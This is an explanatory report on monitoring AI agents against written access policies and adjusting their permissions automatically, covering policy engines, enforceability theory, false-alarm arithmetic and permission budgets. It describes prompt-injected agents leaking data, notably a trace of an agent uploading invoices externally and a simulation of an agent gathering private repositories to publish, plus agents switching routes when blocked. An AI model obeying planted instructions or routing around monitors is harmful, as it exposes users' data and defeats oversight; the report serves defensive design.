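# Monitoring AI Agents Against Their Access Policies and Adjusting Their Permissions Automatically

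## The written policy, the granted permissions and the agent's actions

Organisations that use AI agents in their own systems usually write down what those agents may do. Access-policy monitoring means recording what an agent does and comparing the record with the written rules. Some monitoring systems also remove or restore permissions based on that comparison, without waiting for anyone's approval. It is still unclear how far an organisation can trust these automatic changes and which decisions still need a person.

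The agents in this report are large language models (LLMs, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes them as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, the model searches the mailbox, opens the messages and writes a file, with each call depending on the result of the one before. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns that text into calls, and a billing system or mail server accepts a call because it arrives with a credential, usually a token that stands for a set of rights. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards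 and Technology (NIST), describes a common arrangement in which agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which relies on OAuth, an older standard for issuing tokens, to authorise the calls.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or the notes field of an invoice, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. No one can simply stop agents from following instructions they find in text, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents also do this when they read a tool's documentation.

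### Three sets and the gaps between them

A customer-support agent's declared policy might consist of three written rules: it may read its own customers' invoices, it may refund up to 200 euros, and it may not send customer data outside the company.

The permissions the agent has been granted may not match its written policy. Suppose the company gave the agent a billing token that gives access to every customer's invoices, because the billing system offers no narrower one. Its payment token has a limit of 150 euros, which someone copied from an older system. The agent can also send email and upload files to any destination.

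D is the set of actions that the declared policy permits, G is the set that the agent's credentials and tools allow, and U is the set that appears in the trace (the time-ordered record of the agent's actions). Most of the subject concerns the differences between these sets.

| Gap | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| In U, outside D | Deviation | The agent uploads invoices to an outside service |
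| In G, outside D | Excess authority | The billing token opens other agents' customers' invoices |
| In D, outside G | Permitted work blocked | A refund of 180 euros fails |
| In D, never in U | Permitted but unused | The agent has never refunded more than 100 euros |

Unlike a deviation, excess authority does not break a rule. It makes a deviation possible, and it can go unnoticed for years. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) argues that most current agents have a lot of excess authority because access tends to be all or nothing. For example, a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give it access to the whole calendar interface, including the power to read and change every existing event. If asked to find room for a meeting, the agent might delete one of those events.

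Excess authority can also creep in after someone has written a perfectly good rule. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the case of a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The structured policy records both the content and the recipient. The credential that the system then issues carries only a general permission to send mail, so the mail server checks it, finds it valid, and delivers a message to Bob. Every component has worked correctly. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that failed as

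α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, E the effects those controls allow, α a mapping that restates concrete effects in the policy's own vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ the set of effects that the policy permits. In the shorthand above, G must lie inside D. A program can check this mechanically under certain assumptions: the policy and the tools' effects must both be in a restricted logic where such questions always have a computable answer, α must never understate what a call touches, and the tools must have no way around the enforcement point (the place where software checks an action and can block it). That is a lot to ask. The support agent falls at the first hurdle, because nobody has defined "customer data" in any logic.

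In the opposite failure, part of D lies outside G, so the agent can't do some of the work the policy allows. This doesn't breach the policy, but staff who keep hitting a 150-euro limit will ask for a token with a higher one, which may well exceed the policy's limit of 200 euros.

Permissions that the policy allows but the agent never uses are the natural target for automatic tightening, but the trace is a poor guide to which ones the agent can do without. If the agent issues no refund above 100 euros for three months, it may never need to, or it may need to only in a rare event such as a product recall. U is also incomplete because a trace holds only the actions that pass a recording point.

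The boundary of D is also unclear. If the policy allows refunds of "up to 200 euros" and an agent issues two refunds of 150 euros on the same invoice, each refund is within the limit, but whether the pair is allowed depends on whether the limit applies per refund, per invoice or per customer. Zhou and Zhang note that for limits that accumulate, the sets have to contain whole histories of actions, because checking calls one at a time will miss the total.

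### Least privilege, roles and attributes

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. This is stricter than keeping the granted permissions (G) within the declared policy (D). For example, if a customer only wants a copy of an old invoice, the agent's permission to issue refunds is an over-grant, because the policy allows it but the task doesn't need it. An under-grant is a permission that the task needs and the agent lacks.

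*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes several ways organisations have expressed who may do what. The oldest one relevant here is a list attached to each resource, naming the people who may use it. Nobody reliably prunes these lists, so users accumulate privileges. Role-based access control replaces names with roles. An administrator decides once what a Manager or an Analyst may do, then assigns people to the role. The support agent could have a "support" role with the right to read invoices and issue refunds. But a shared role can't limit each agent to its own customers' invoices, because each agent has different customers. Creating a separate role for every agent and its customers would lead to too many roles, a problem the guide calls "role explosion".

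Attribute-based access control handles the case more naturally. It decides each request by applying rules to attributes of the requester and the resource, and to conditions such as the time of day. In Hu and colleagues' example, every nurse practitioner in cardiology may view the records of heart patients, and a new nurse gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, with no change to the rule. For the support agent, each invoice needs an attribute naming the agent responsible for the customer, and someone has to keep that attribute correct. If a customer moves to another agent on Monday and the database isn't updated until Thursday, the old agent will keep access to the invoices for three days and the new agent will be refused, even though the rule is correct.

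Hu and colleagues also distinguish natural-language policy, which is written for people to read and may be ambiguous, from digital policy, which a machine can execute. The three sentences about the support agent are natural-language policy.

### What a policy engine does with a request

A policy engine is a program that checks a request against a set of digital rules and returns a decision. In Cedar, a policy language with an engine of the same name, a request has four parts: who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource), and the circumstances of the request (the context). Here is a Cedar rule for the agent's refunds.

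```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"support-7",
    action == Action::"issueRefund",
    resource is Invoice
)
when {
    resource.assignedAgent == principal &&
    context.amountInCents <= 20000
};
```

- `permit (` sets the effect. A rule either permits or forbids.
- `principal == Agent::"support-7"` limits the rule to one agent.
- `action == Action::"issueRefund"` limits it to one operation, so this rule gives no right to read anything.
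- `resource is Invoice` accepts any invoice at all. The narrowing comes further down.
- `when {` opens the conditions, all of which must hold.
- `resource.assignedAgent == principal` compares an attribute of the invoice with the identity of the requester. This is the attribute-based part.
- `context.amountInCents <= 20000` caps the refund at 200 euros.

A request to refund 180 euros on one of the agent's own invoices satisfies every line, so the engine returns Allow if no other rule forbids it. A request for 250 euros fails the last condition. No other rule permits it, so the engine returns Deny, which is Cedar's default. A satisfied `forbid` rule overrides any number of satisfied `permit` rules.

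The written refund rule gives an amount but doesn't specify whose invoices it covers. Whoever wrote the code added the condition about the assigned agent, probably sensibly. Translating a policy into code can also introduce smaller mismatches. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as a refund of $500 or less, but its code tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

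The ban on sending customer data outside the company is much harder to encode. A `forbid` rule on outgoing mail could test whether the message contains customer data and whether the recipient's address belongs to the company. But another program has to determine whether the message contains customer data, and the engine accepts that program's answer without checking it. Errors can also disable the ban. If a rule refers to a missing attribute, evaluation fails and Cedar skips the rule. Skipping a `permit` rule is harmless, but if a `forbid` rule is skipped, a general permission to send mail still applies. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that adding one faulty rule to a hundred good ones could not shut down an application. The engine reports the error, so the application can still refuse the request. A company that relies on `forbid` rules as a safeguard would want to build in that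 refusal.

Hu and colleagues distinguish the policy decision point, which computes the engine's decision, from the policy enforcement point, which carries it out. A decision of Deny stops the refund only if the payment call passes through an enforcement point.

### Six lines of a trace

Suppose the company has not yet connected an engine to the agent's tools, and the agent's trace for one morning looks like this.

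| Line | Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Read invoice 3107 | Belongs to customer 88, one of the agent's own |
| 2 | 10:04 | Refund 45 euros on invoice 3107 | Paid |
| 3 | 10:05 | Email invoice 3107 to customer 88's private address | Sent |
| 4 | 10:20 | Read the invoices of all its own customers | 212 invoices returned |
| 5 | 10:24 | Upload those invoices to an outside spreadsheet service | Accepted |
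| 6 | 10:31 | Read invoice 4410 | Belongs to customer 91, one of the agent's own |

The upload at line 5 breaches the policy under any reading, because it sent customer data outside the company. The trace alone doesn't show why it happened. Invoice 3107 may have contained a planted instruction, or the model may have used a spreadsheet service because it was convenient for some task it had been given.

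The agent reads 212 invoices at line 4. That is unusual if it normally opens a dozen a day, but the policy permits it because every invoice belongs to one of the agent's own customers. This is drift, a change from the agent's past behavior, without deviation. In hindsight the reads look like preparation for the upload, but at 10:20 they would have looked the same as the start of a quarterly summary that a manager had requested.

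The rules don't settle whether line 3 is a violation. Customer 88's invoice is customer data, and her private mailbox is outside the company, so on a literal reading the agent broke the rule. That reading would also forbid it from ever sending anyone a receipt. Whoever wrote the rule almost certainly meant to prevent leaks to third parties, but didn't write that. If a programmer adds a `forbid` rule that tests the recipient's address, it will block the email, and the programmer will have decided a question of company policy, possibly without realising it.

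Line 6 is ordinary work. It also shows the agent carrying on with all its permissions intact, seven minutes after the breach.

### Record, compare, flag, adjust

A monitoring system with automatic adjustment runs through the same four steps over and over.

The log of the agent's actions records each call with its arguments, the identity used to make it and the result. For this agent, the obvious place to record calls is the gateway between the model and its tools.

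The monitor compares the agent's call with the declared policy. If someone has translated a rule into code, a policy engine can make this comparison exactly and consistently. If the rule exists only in prose, a person or another language model has to interpret it. Christodorescu and colleagues are wary of relying on a model for security at this step. A monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and attackers have techniques for finding requests that will succeed. The same objection applies to relying only on a policy written into the agent's own instructions.

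The monitor flags whatever needs attention, ideally with a reason. An action might violate the policy, differ from the agent's past behaviour, or be something the policy doesn't cover. Each reason calls for a different response, and a single suspicion score wouldn't show which one applies.

Then it adjusts. The responses open to it, from mildest to most severe, are:

1. Log the action and do nothing else.
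2. Alert someone, while the action goes ahead.
3. Ask a person, and hold the action until the answer comes.
4. Block this call, leaving the agent's permissions as they were.
5. Remove the permission, so that later calls of the same kind also fail.
6. Suspend the agent altogether.

Strictly, only removal and suspension change G. The responses are ordered by how much the agent loses, which is a poor measure of how much harm each one prevents. Blocking the upload at 10:24 would have kept 212 invoices inside the company, while suspending the agent at 10:25 would have been too late to keep any of them there. According to Zhou and Zhang, what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has got: it stops future reads, but it doesn't by itself cancel a request that another service has already accepted, and it cannot recall information that has reached its recipient. Checking a call before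 it runs is therefore much more useful than checking it afterwards, though it delays every call.

For the six lines above, a reasonable setting would block line 5, raise an alert on line 4 and send line 3 to a person for approval. Removing the agent's right to read invoices after line 4 would be a mistake if the manager's quarterly summary was real, and the monitor can't verify that. Sending everything to a person wouldn't work either, because a reviewer who gets forty requests an hour will start approving them unread.

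The scope of the person's answer must also be clear. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a decision that resolves a choice within an existing grant from one that expands the grant. Only someone with authority over the grant can make the second kind. A yes to the email at line 3 could mean "this one is fine" or "customers may always receive their own invoices", and the second meaning would amend the declared policy. Automatic adjustment should change G but not D, because a monitor that could also rewrite D could eliminate any deviation by permitting it.

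### Why agents strain ordinary access control

These mechanisms are not new, and they work tolerably well for conventional software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android, whose makers define a list of permissions. A developer picks the ones an app needs, and anyone who doubts the choice can analyse the app's code to see what each permission is for. An agent is given a request in ordinary language and the model works out the steps as it goes, so there is no fixed program to analyse.

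In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to report that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not access anything else in the user's session. No one could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system can wipe the agent's memory and derive a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Or it can adjust the existing policy while the memory still holds text from the web page, some of which an attacker may have written.

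The permissions an agent needs for a task also depend on the method it chooses. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for producing the same report. In the first, the agent processes the approved records on the user's own systems. In the second, it collects additional data and sends everything to an outside company for analysis. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so a system that removes only the permissions a plan doesn't need would remove none, and the agent would still hold far more than the task requires. They propose that the planner first look for an adequate plan that the current grant already covers, and request more permissions only if it finds none.

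Running work in parallel makes the problem worse. In another of their examples, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two others and lets each of them buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A retry after a timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase. Retries are harder to handle with an agent than with an ordinary program, because the agent may change the arguments or switch tools on the second attempt, so nothing marks the new request as a repeat.

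In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether authorisation policies can update themselves when an agent gains new tools. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and in October 2026 NIST followed it with ten design tenets. These would keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and would separate what it may do from what it decides to try. They would also keep a record of its actions that it cannot alter, and involve people when the stakes are higher. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

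## What theory says monitoring can enforce and tightening can guarantee

Long before language models, computer scientists worked out which rules a monitor can enforce on a program whose next step it can't predict. Their results apply almost unchanged to agents, because a monitor at an agent's gateway can also base its decisions only on past calls and the pending one.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

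In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and can only halt it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where each violation occurs at a definite point and nothing the program does later can repair it. For example, "The agent never refunds more than 200 euros" is a safety property, because a 250-euro refund breaks the rule as soon as the agent pays it, whatever the agent does afterwards.

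The monitor observes one run of the program at a time, so the policy must be something that a single run either satisfies or violates. The monitor also can't predict later steps, so it must halt any run that would violate the policy if the program stopped at that point, even if a later step might have corrected the violation. Finally, the monitor has to act at some point, so every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

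Schneider represents each enforceable rule as an automaton, a machine that moves between states as the program acts. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows sending. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to another state, which has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

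Here is how the result applies to some rules that a company might write for the customer-support agent.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping calls? |
|---|---|
| Read only its own customers' invoices | Yes, from the call and the invoice's attributes |
| Refund at most 200 euros per customer per day | Yes, if the monitor keeps a running total |
| Email the customer a confirmation after every refund | No, because the agent could always still send it later |
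| Send that confirmation within ten minutes | No, because the monitor can't stop the clock |
| Let no outsider learn anything about a customer's invoices | No, because the answer depends on runs that didn't happen |

The ten-minute rule is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider uses a similar rule, a limit on how many seconds someone may wait for a resource, to show that some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor can't enforce the ten-minute rule by halting the agent, because the email would still not be sent.

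A monitor cannot enforce the last rule, which concerns information flow, because a single trace doesn't show whether information leaked. Suppose an outsider asks the agent a question and the agent answers "yes". The outsider learns something about the invoices only if the agent would have answered "no" had their contents been different, and the trace is the same whether or not it would have. Monitors described as preventing information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, such as the ban on sending after reading. That ban would stop the support agent from emailing a customer once it had opened her invoice, which is a large part of its job.

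Even when a rule is enforceable, a monitor needs a complete list of the ways to break it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the definition of sending must include them all. For an agent, these might include email, uploads, comments in shared documents, and web addresses with data packed into them. Whether a particular monitor detects all of these has to be measured.

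### Holding an action back until it is safe

Schneider's monitors can only halt the program they watch. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what a monitor gains from also being able to suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor, called an edit automaton, must ensure that everything reaching the outside world complies with the policy (soundness) and that a run that already complied keeps its meaning (transparency).

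An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions while simulating their success, then release them once the whole sequence turns out to be legal, much as a database handles a transaction. It can therefore enforce rules that a run may break temporarily, such as a requirement that any program that acts must eventually write an audit record. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every computable renewal property, provided that doing nothing counts as compliant. A renewal property is a policy under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state. The class includes all safety properties and some others, but it excludes some useful rules, such as one requiring a program to close every resource it opens. If the program always has at least one resource open, the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it has held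 back.

For the support agent, an edit automaton could hold each refund until the agent had written the confirmation email, and then release both. This works if the refund can wait, but not if the email must quote a payment reference, because the bank produces that reference only after it has paid. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email was never sent.

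Much of what agents do is like this. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) models a gate that must decide on each irreversible call before it runs. He proves that a gate with accurate information can enforce exactly those safety policies whose state it can track. It can't enforce any more policies by substituting harmless actions for forbidden ones. His example of a rule the gate can't enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, which is nearly identical to the support agent's rule. The company would do better to make the payment service send the confirmation.

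Ray's result also assumes that the gate gets true answers to questions such as "does this message contain personal data?" In practice another model supplies the answers, and its mistakes accumulate. If that model misses 1% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that makes fifty forbidden attempts has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one through.

### Limits that depend on earlier actions

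A cap on daily refunds is a safety property, but it can't be checked from a single call. Ray gives the general form for money transfers. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the new total stays within the cap. The day has to come from a clock the agent can't influence.

Another advantage of counters that only go up is that, under some further restrictions, a program can determine whether a rule built from them could ever block anything. Ray shows that no program can do this for every rule if the policy language also allows two counters that can go down and be tested for zero. An administrator could then write a prohibition that never blocks anything, and no checking tool would be guaranteed to find it.

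The history a monitor checks also has to cover every agent that shares the limit. In Zhou and Zhang's example, two purchasing agents each buy the one item they are permitted, so each agent's trace passes. The merged trace fails because it contains two purchases and the user wanted only one. Checking the separate traces more carefully can't catch this, because neither contains the violation on its own.

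A shared counter helps only if agents can't read it at the same moment. Suppose two support agents share a limit of 200 euros per customer per day, and one proposes a refund of 150 euros while the other proposes one of 120. If both read the counter at zero, both refunds pass and the customer receives 270 euros. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the counter and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. Once the first agent has reserved 150 euros, only 50 remain, so the gate refuses the second agent's request.

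The reservation also has to survive failures. If the payment service times out, no one knows whether the customer has been paid. Zhou and Zhang would keep the amount reserved until the service confirms what happened, because releasing it early would let another agent spend money that may already be gone. They would also keep a record of the authorisation under which the agent made the request.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Someone reviewing the permissions one at a time could find each of them harmless. The model therefore treats agents' permissions as a possible combination whenever the agents can influence one another through shared files or direct messages. This is deliberately cautious, since the model doesn't establish that anything has passed between them.

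### A task has no single minimum set of permissions

Under least privilege, a task usually has several correct sets of permissions rather than one that a monitor could find and enforce. Suppose customer 88 asks how much she spent last year. The agent can add up her twelve invoices, which requires access to documents full of personal details, or it can get her total from the ledger service, which requires access to a service that may provide any customer's total.

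Neither set of permissions contains the other. They have nothing in common, so granting only what every plan needs would mean granting nothing, while granting what any plan might need would give the agent more than either plan uses. This is why Zhou and Zhang would have the planner look first for a plan that the current grant covers. They write the condition as

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

where g is the goal, Π_q(g) the set of plans that achieve it to a required quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. If several plans qualify, the agent should compare how much access and disclosure each involves, along with its cost and the effort it asks of the user. Some comparisons, such as twelve detailed invoices against a ledger that covers every customer, have no neutral answer and depend on the company's policy.

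Agents don't reliably choose the plan that needs fewer privileges on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the eleven models tested chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases.

This matters for any system that learns permissions from traces, because a trace records only the plans the agent chose. If the support agent has always opened individual invoices, the monitor will classify ledger access as unused and remove it. The permissions will then match the agent's past behavior, even if using the ledger would have exposed less. An agent may also need to explore before it can tell which plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving it limited permission to do so.

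### When removing permissions can't break a rule

There is one case in which automatic tightening is safe by construction. Suppose the declared policy is allow-only, meaning that it lists permitted actions, forbids everything else and imposes no duties. If the granted permissions lie inside the policy (G ⊆ D) and the monitor removes some of them, leaving G′, then

G′ ⊆ G ⊆ D

and the agent still can't break the policy. The monitor doesn't have to understand the task, and it doesn't even need a good reason for the removal. Schneider states the same fact for whole runs: ruling out more runs never violates a safety property. This is the justification for designs such as Progent, which, as Parkinson and colleagues describe it, narrows an agent's policy automatically but expands it only with approval.

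The guarantee covers only compliance. Schneider gives the extreme case of a policy that permits no runs. An agent with no permissions complies with every allow-only policy but does no work.

If a policy includes duties, tightening permissions can even make the agent violate it. For example, if the agent must email a confirmation after each refund and the monitor revokes its email permission, the next refund will lead to a violation. Timing also matters when several actions belong together. If the agent must enter each refund in the accounts after paying it, a monitor that revokes its permissions between the two steps leaves the books wrong, although it could safely have revoked either permission before the payment.

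Tightening can also leak information. Suppose the agent sends an outside partner a short report every Friday, whatever happened that week. The monitor then starts blocking the report in any week when the agent opened a fraud file. Although the monitor only removes possible runs, the partner can now guess why a report is missing, and knows when one arrives that the agent opened no fraud file that week. Schneider makes the formal point that a set of runs can satisfy an information-flow policy while a subset of it does not.

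Some changes meant to reduce an agent's access can increase it. For example, in a policy language with both `permit` and `forbid` rules, removing an agent from a group may give it more access if a `forbid` rule applied only to members of that group. An automatic system should therefore compare what the agent can do before and after a change, not just count the entries it has deleted.

The effect of tightening can also depend on how the agent reacts to a refusal. If its permissions already lie inside the policy, it can't do anything forbidden, however it reacts. If they don't, it may try another way to do the same thing. The support agent's permissions let it both email and upload files to any destination, so if it can no longer upload invoices, it may email them instead. Removing the upload permission reduces the number of possible deviations from the policy, but it may make one of the remaining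 ones more likely.

Ray tested for such reactions by running an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate in front of its tools. With a lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 22 only when it was present. With a strict gate, the figures were 34 and 5. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but Ray treats them as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next. If so, nobody can predict a gate's effect by scoring it on recordings of an agent that ran without one.

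In a larger comparison of 949 episodes per condition, the strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Rare deviations and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are deviations. A monitor detects 99% of deviations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions, which would be an excellent result for a program that has to judge meaning. It will correctly flag 99 deviations. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,900 actions, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of flags that are real is

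99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Reviewing the month's 10,098 flags at two minutes each would take a person almost 340 hours. If the monitor removed a permission at every flag, about 99 in 100 removals would be wrong.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Axelsson showed that when attacks are rare, a detector's false alarm rate limits its usefulness far more than its detection rate does, though people tend to judge detectors by how many attacks they catch. In the example above, raising detection from 99% to 100% adds one real flag. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

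Security teams already deal with proportions this low. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, far below the 1% in the calculation.

Test results can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in deployment, because researchers often test on data where failures are common. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97 to 99% of the detector's flags were correct, but 144 of the 165 runs in that test were failures. The paper warns that no real deployment has such a failure rate and that most flags would be false alarms in practice. At its main setting, the detector flags 10% of good runs. If one run in a hundred failed, only about 9% of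 flags at that setting would be correct, even if the detector caught every failure. The paper recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle.

A second monitor helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same error rates and checks every action, and the system acts only when both monitors flag the same action. Both will flag about 98 deviations and 100 legitimate actions, so about half of the joint flags are correct. But two language models reading the same trace will often make the same mistake for the same reason, and then the second one helps much less.

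The arithmetic doesn't apply equally to every rule. A policy engine that compares a refund with a limit of 200 euros makes no random errors, so its refusals are correct under the rule as encoded. False alarms come from judgements about meaning and from drift. Automatically blocking a call that breaks an exact numerical rule is therefore far more reliable than automatically revoking a permission because of unusual behaviour.

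### Rare needs and unused permissions

The same kind of calculation applies to permissions that an agent doesn't seem to use. Suppose it needs a certain permission in 1% of its tasks. If the tasks are independent, the probability that it never uses the permission in 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A monitor that removes any permission that went unused in the last 100 tasks therefore has a 37% chance of removing this one. If it does, the agent has a 63% chance of needing the permission at least once in its next 100 tasks.

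Agents usually hold more than one such permission. If an agent has twenty, each needed independently in 1% of tasks, the monitor would remove about seven on average, and the chance that it would remove none is roughly 1 in 9,000. A longer record reduces the risk only slowly, since the monitor would have to watch about 300 tasks before the chance of never seeing a particular permission used fell to 5%.

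Real needs are also less regular than this. If the support agent issues large refunds only during a product recall, three months without a recall contain almost no information about recalls, even though they look like thousands of independent observations.

Wrongly removing a permission does little harm if the agent can get it back within seconds, after a check. But if someone has to file a request and wait days, staff will learn to ask for broad permissions and keep them.

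### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions to agents instead of trying to find one correct set. Under their scheme, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with few permissions and borrows more when a task requires them, and each loan draws on a limited budget. A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials and tracks the budget, and the agent's model can't alter the credentials or the budget records.

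Access budgets are older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secret documents. Later schemes for people relied partly on users' fear of being audited if they ran out. Agents don't have that fear, so here the issuer enforces the budget directly.

Each agent has three boundaries. The baseline is the set of permissions it always holds. The envelope, which its owner sets, is the most it can be granted temporarily without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set the ceiling, which always forbids certain operations and combinations. In the paper's example, the agent is a coding assistant whose user maintains a public code repository, A, contributes to a second public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. Its baseline lets it read reported issues on A and D. Its envelope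 lets it read and write code in all 50 repositories and propose changes to them. The ceiling forbids it from deleting a repository or changing its settings.

The ceiling also forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches the outside world or changes something there. Parkinson and colleagues take this rule from an existing guideline, the Agents Rule of Two. These properties are "sticky". Once an agent has had access to private code, its session counts as containing sensitive data until the session ends, even if the agent gives the access back, because the code may still be in the model's context.

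Borrowed permissions cost a certain number of units per minute:

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

The weight w measures how much an operation can change. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor s, which they call stiffness, rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three dangerous properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with each recent request, including refused ones, so requests made in a burst soon count for much more.

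Because s multiplies the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling increases the charge for every permission the agent has already borrowed. The agent therefore can't reduce the total charge by requesting a dangerous combination piece by piece.

Every loan is a lease that lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, which is an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing. The budget refills at a constant rate r up to a fixed capacity, and the agent's borrowing drains it at rate ρ. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer revokes all permissions above the baseline. The issuer grants a new request only if the budget could sustain the resulting drain for ten minutes. It refers other requests to the owner if they are within the envelope and ceiling.

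This produces a guarantee. Let e be the total weight of the permissions an agent holds above its baseline at a given moment. Over any period of T minutes,

∫ e dt ≤ b + rT + Δ

where b is the budget at the start and Δ is any extra credit that the owner approves. The reasoning is simple bookkeeping. The agent pays at least e units per minute, because s and h are never below 1. It can't spend more than it had at the start plus what came in. With the example's capacity of 600 units and refill of 5 per minute, the limit for an hour is 900. That would allow 15 read permissions for the whole hour, or 5 write permissions renewed whenever their leases ran out. In a session with two dangerous properties every charge triples, so the agent can hold at most a third as much.

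The limit holds whatever the model does, even when an attacker controls it. The rising prices add no further guarantee. They make some actions use more of the budget than others, and the issuer shows the prices to the agent so that it can choose a plan that uses less or return a permission early. Nobody has yet tested whether agents will do that.

A human owner decides all changes to the baseline. The system proposes adding a permission if an agent keeps borrowing it, and proposes removing baseline permissions that go unused, much as cloud right-sizing tools do.

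### The build fix and the injected instruction

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a short simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. They chose the numbers to make the scheme's behaviour visible.

In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in repository A. The agent borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 units per minute, and finds the fault in six minutes. It then borrows write access, which raises the rate to 14 units per minute, and returns both permissions six minutes later. The total is 93 units. If it had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240.

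The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reading first, because it also assumes that the other agent returns nothing early. At the same rates, an agent that borrowed both permissions at the start and returned them after twelve minutes would have used 144 units. So of the 147 units saved, 51 come from reading first and 96 from returning permissions early.

In another task, the agent summarises issues in repository D, and one of them contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent obeys, and from minute 92 it requests read access to one private repository per minute. Its session now has untrusted input and sensitive data, so stiffness is at 3, and the repeated requests raise the cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. At minute 96 it tries to open a pull request on D, which would make the code public. The issuer refuses because this would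 complete the forbidden combination.

By minute 100 the agent has access to eight private repositories and too little budget left for a ninth. The issuer combines the request for the ninth with the next 21 requests into one question to the owner, who sees that an agent meant to be summarising issues is asking for 22 private repositories. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out and the issuer revokes all eight read permissions. At minute 125 the agent tries again to publish, and the issuer refuses again because the session still counts as containing sensitive data.

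The budget limited the agent to eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time for a program to copy all eight. The code stayed private because the ceiling blocked the agent from sending it out, and it would have stayed private even with an unlimited budget. Parkinson and colleagues also conclude that the budget limits exposure but not harm, so any authority whose misuse can't be undone should be restricted by the ceiling or require approval each time.

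The ceiling depends on demanding assumptions. Every action the agent can take must go through the issuer, including actions that use credentials stored inside its tools. If a tool keeps its own token, the agent may have powers that nobody has recorded. The labels must also be correct. If a web-browsing tool is labeled as having no outside channel, but the agent can put code into the addresses it visits, the issuer will allow the leak it was meant to prevent. The baseline must comply with the ceiling from the start, and revocation must take effect within a known time, because the agent can exceed the exposure limit until it does.

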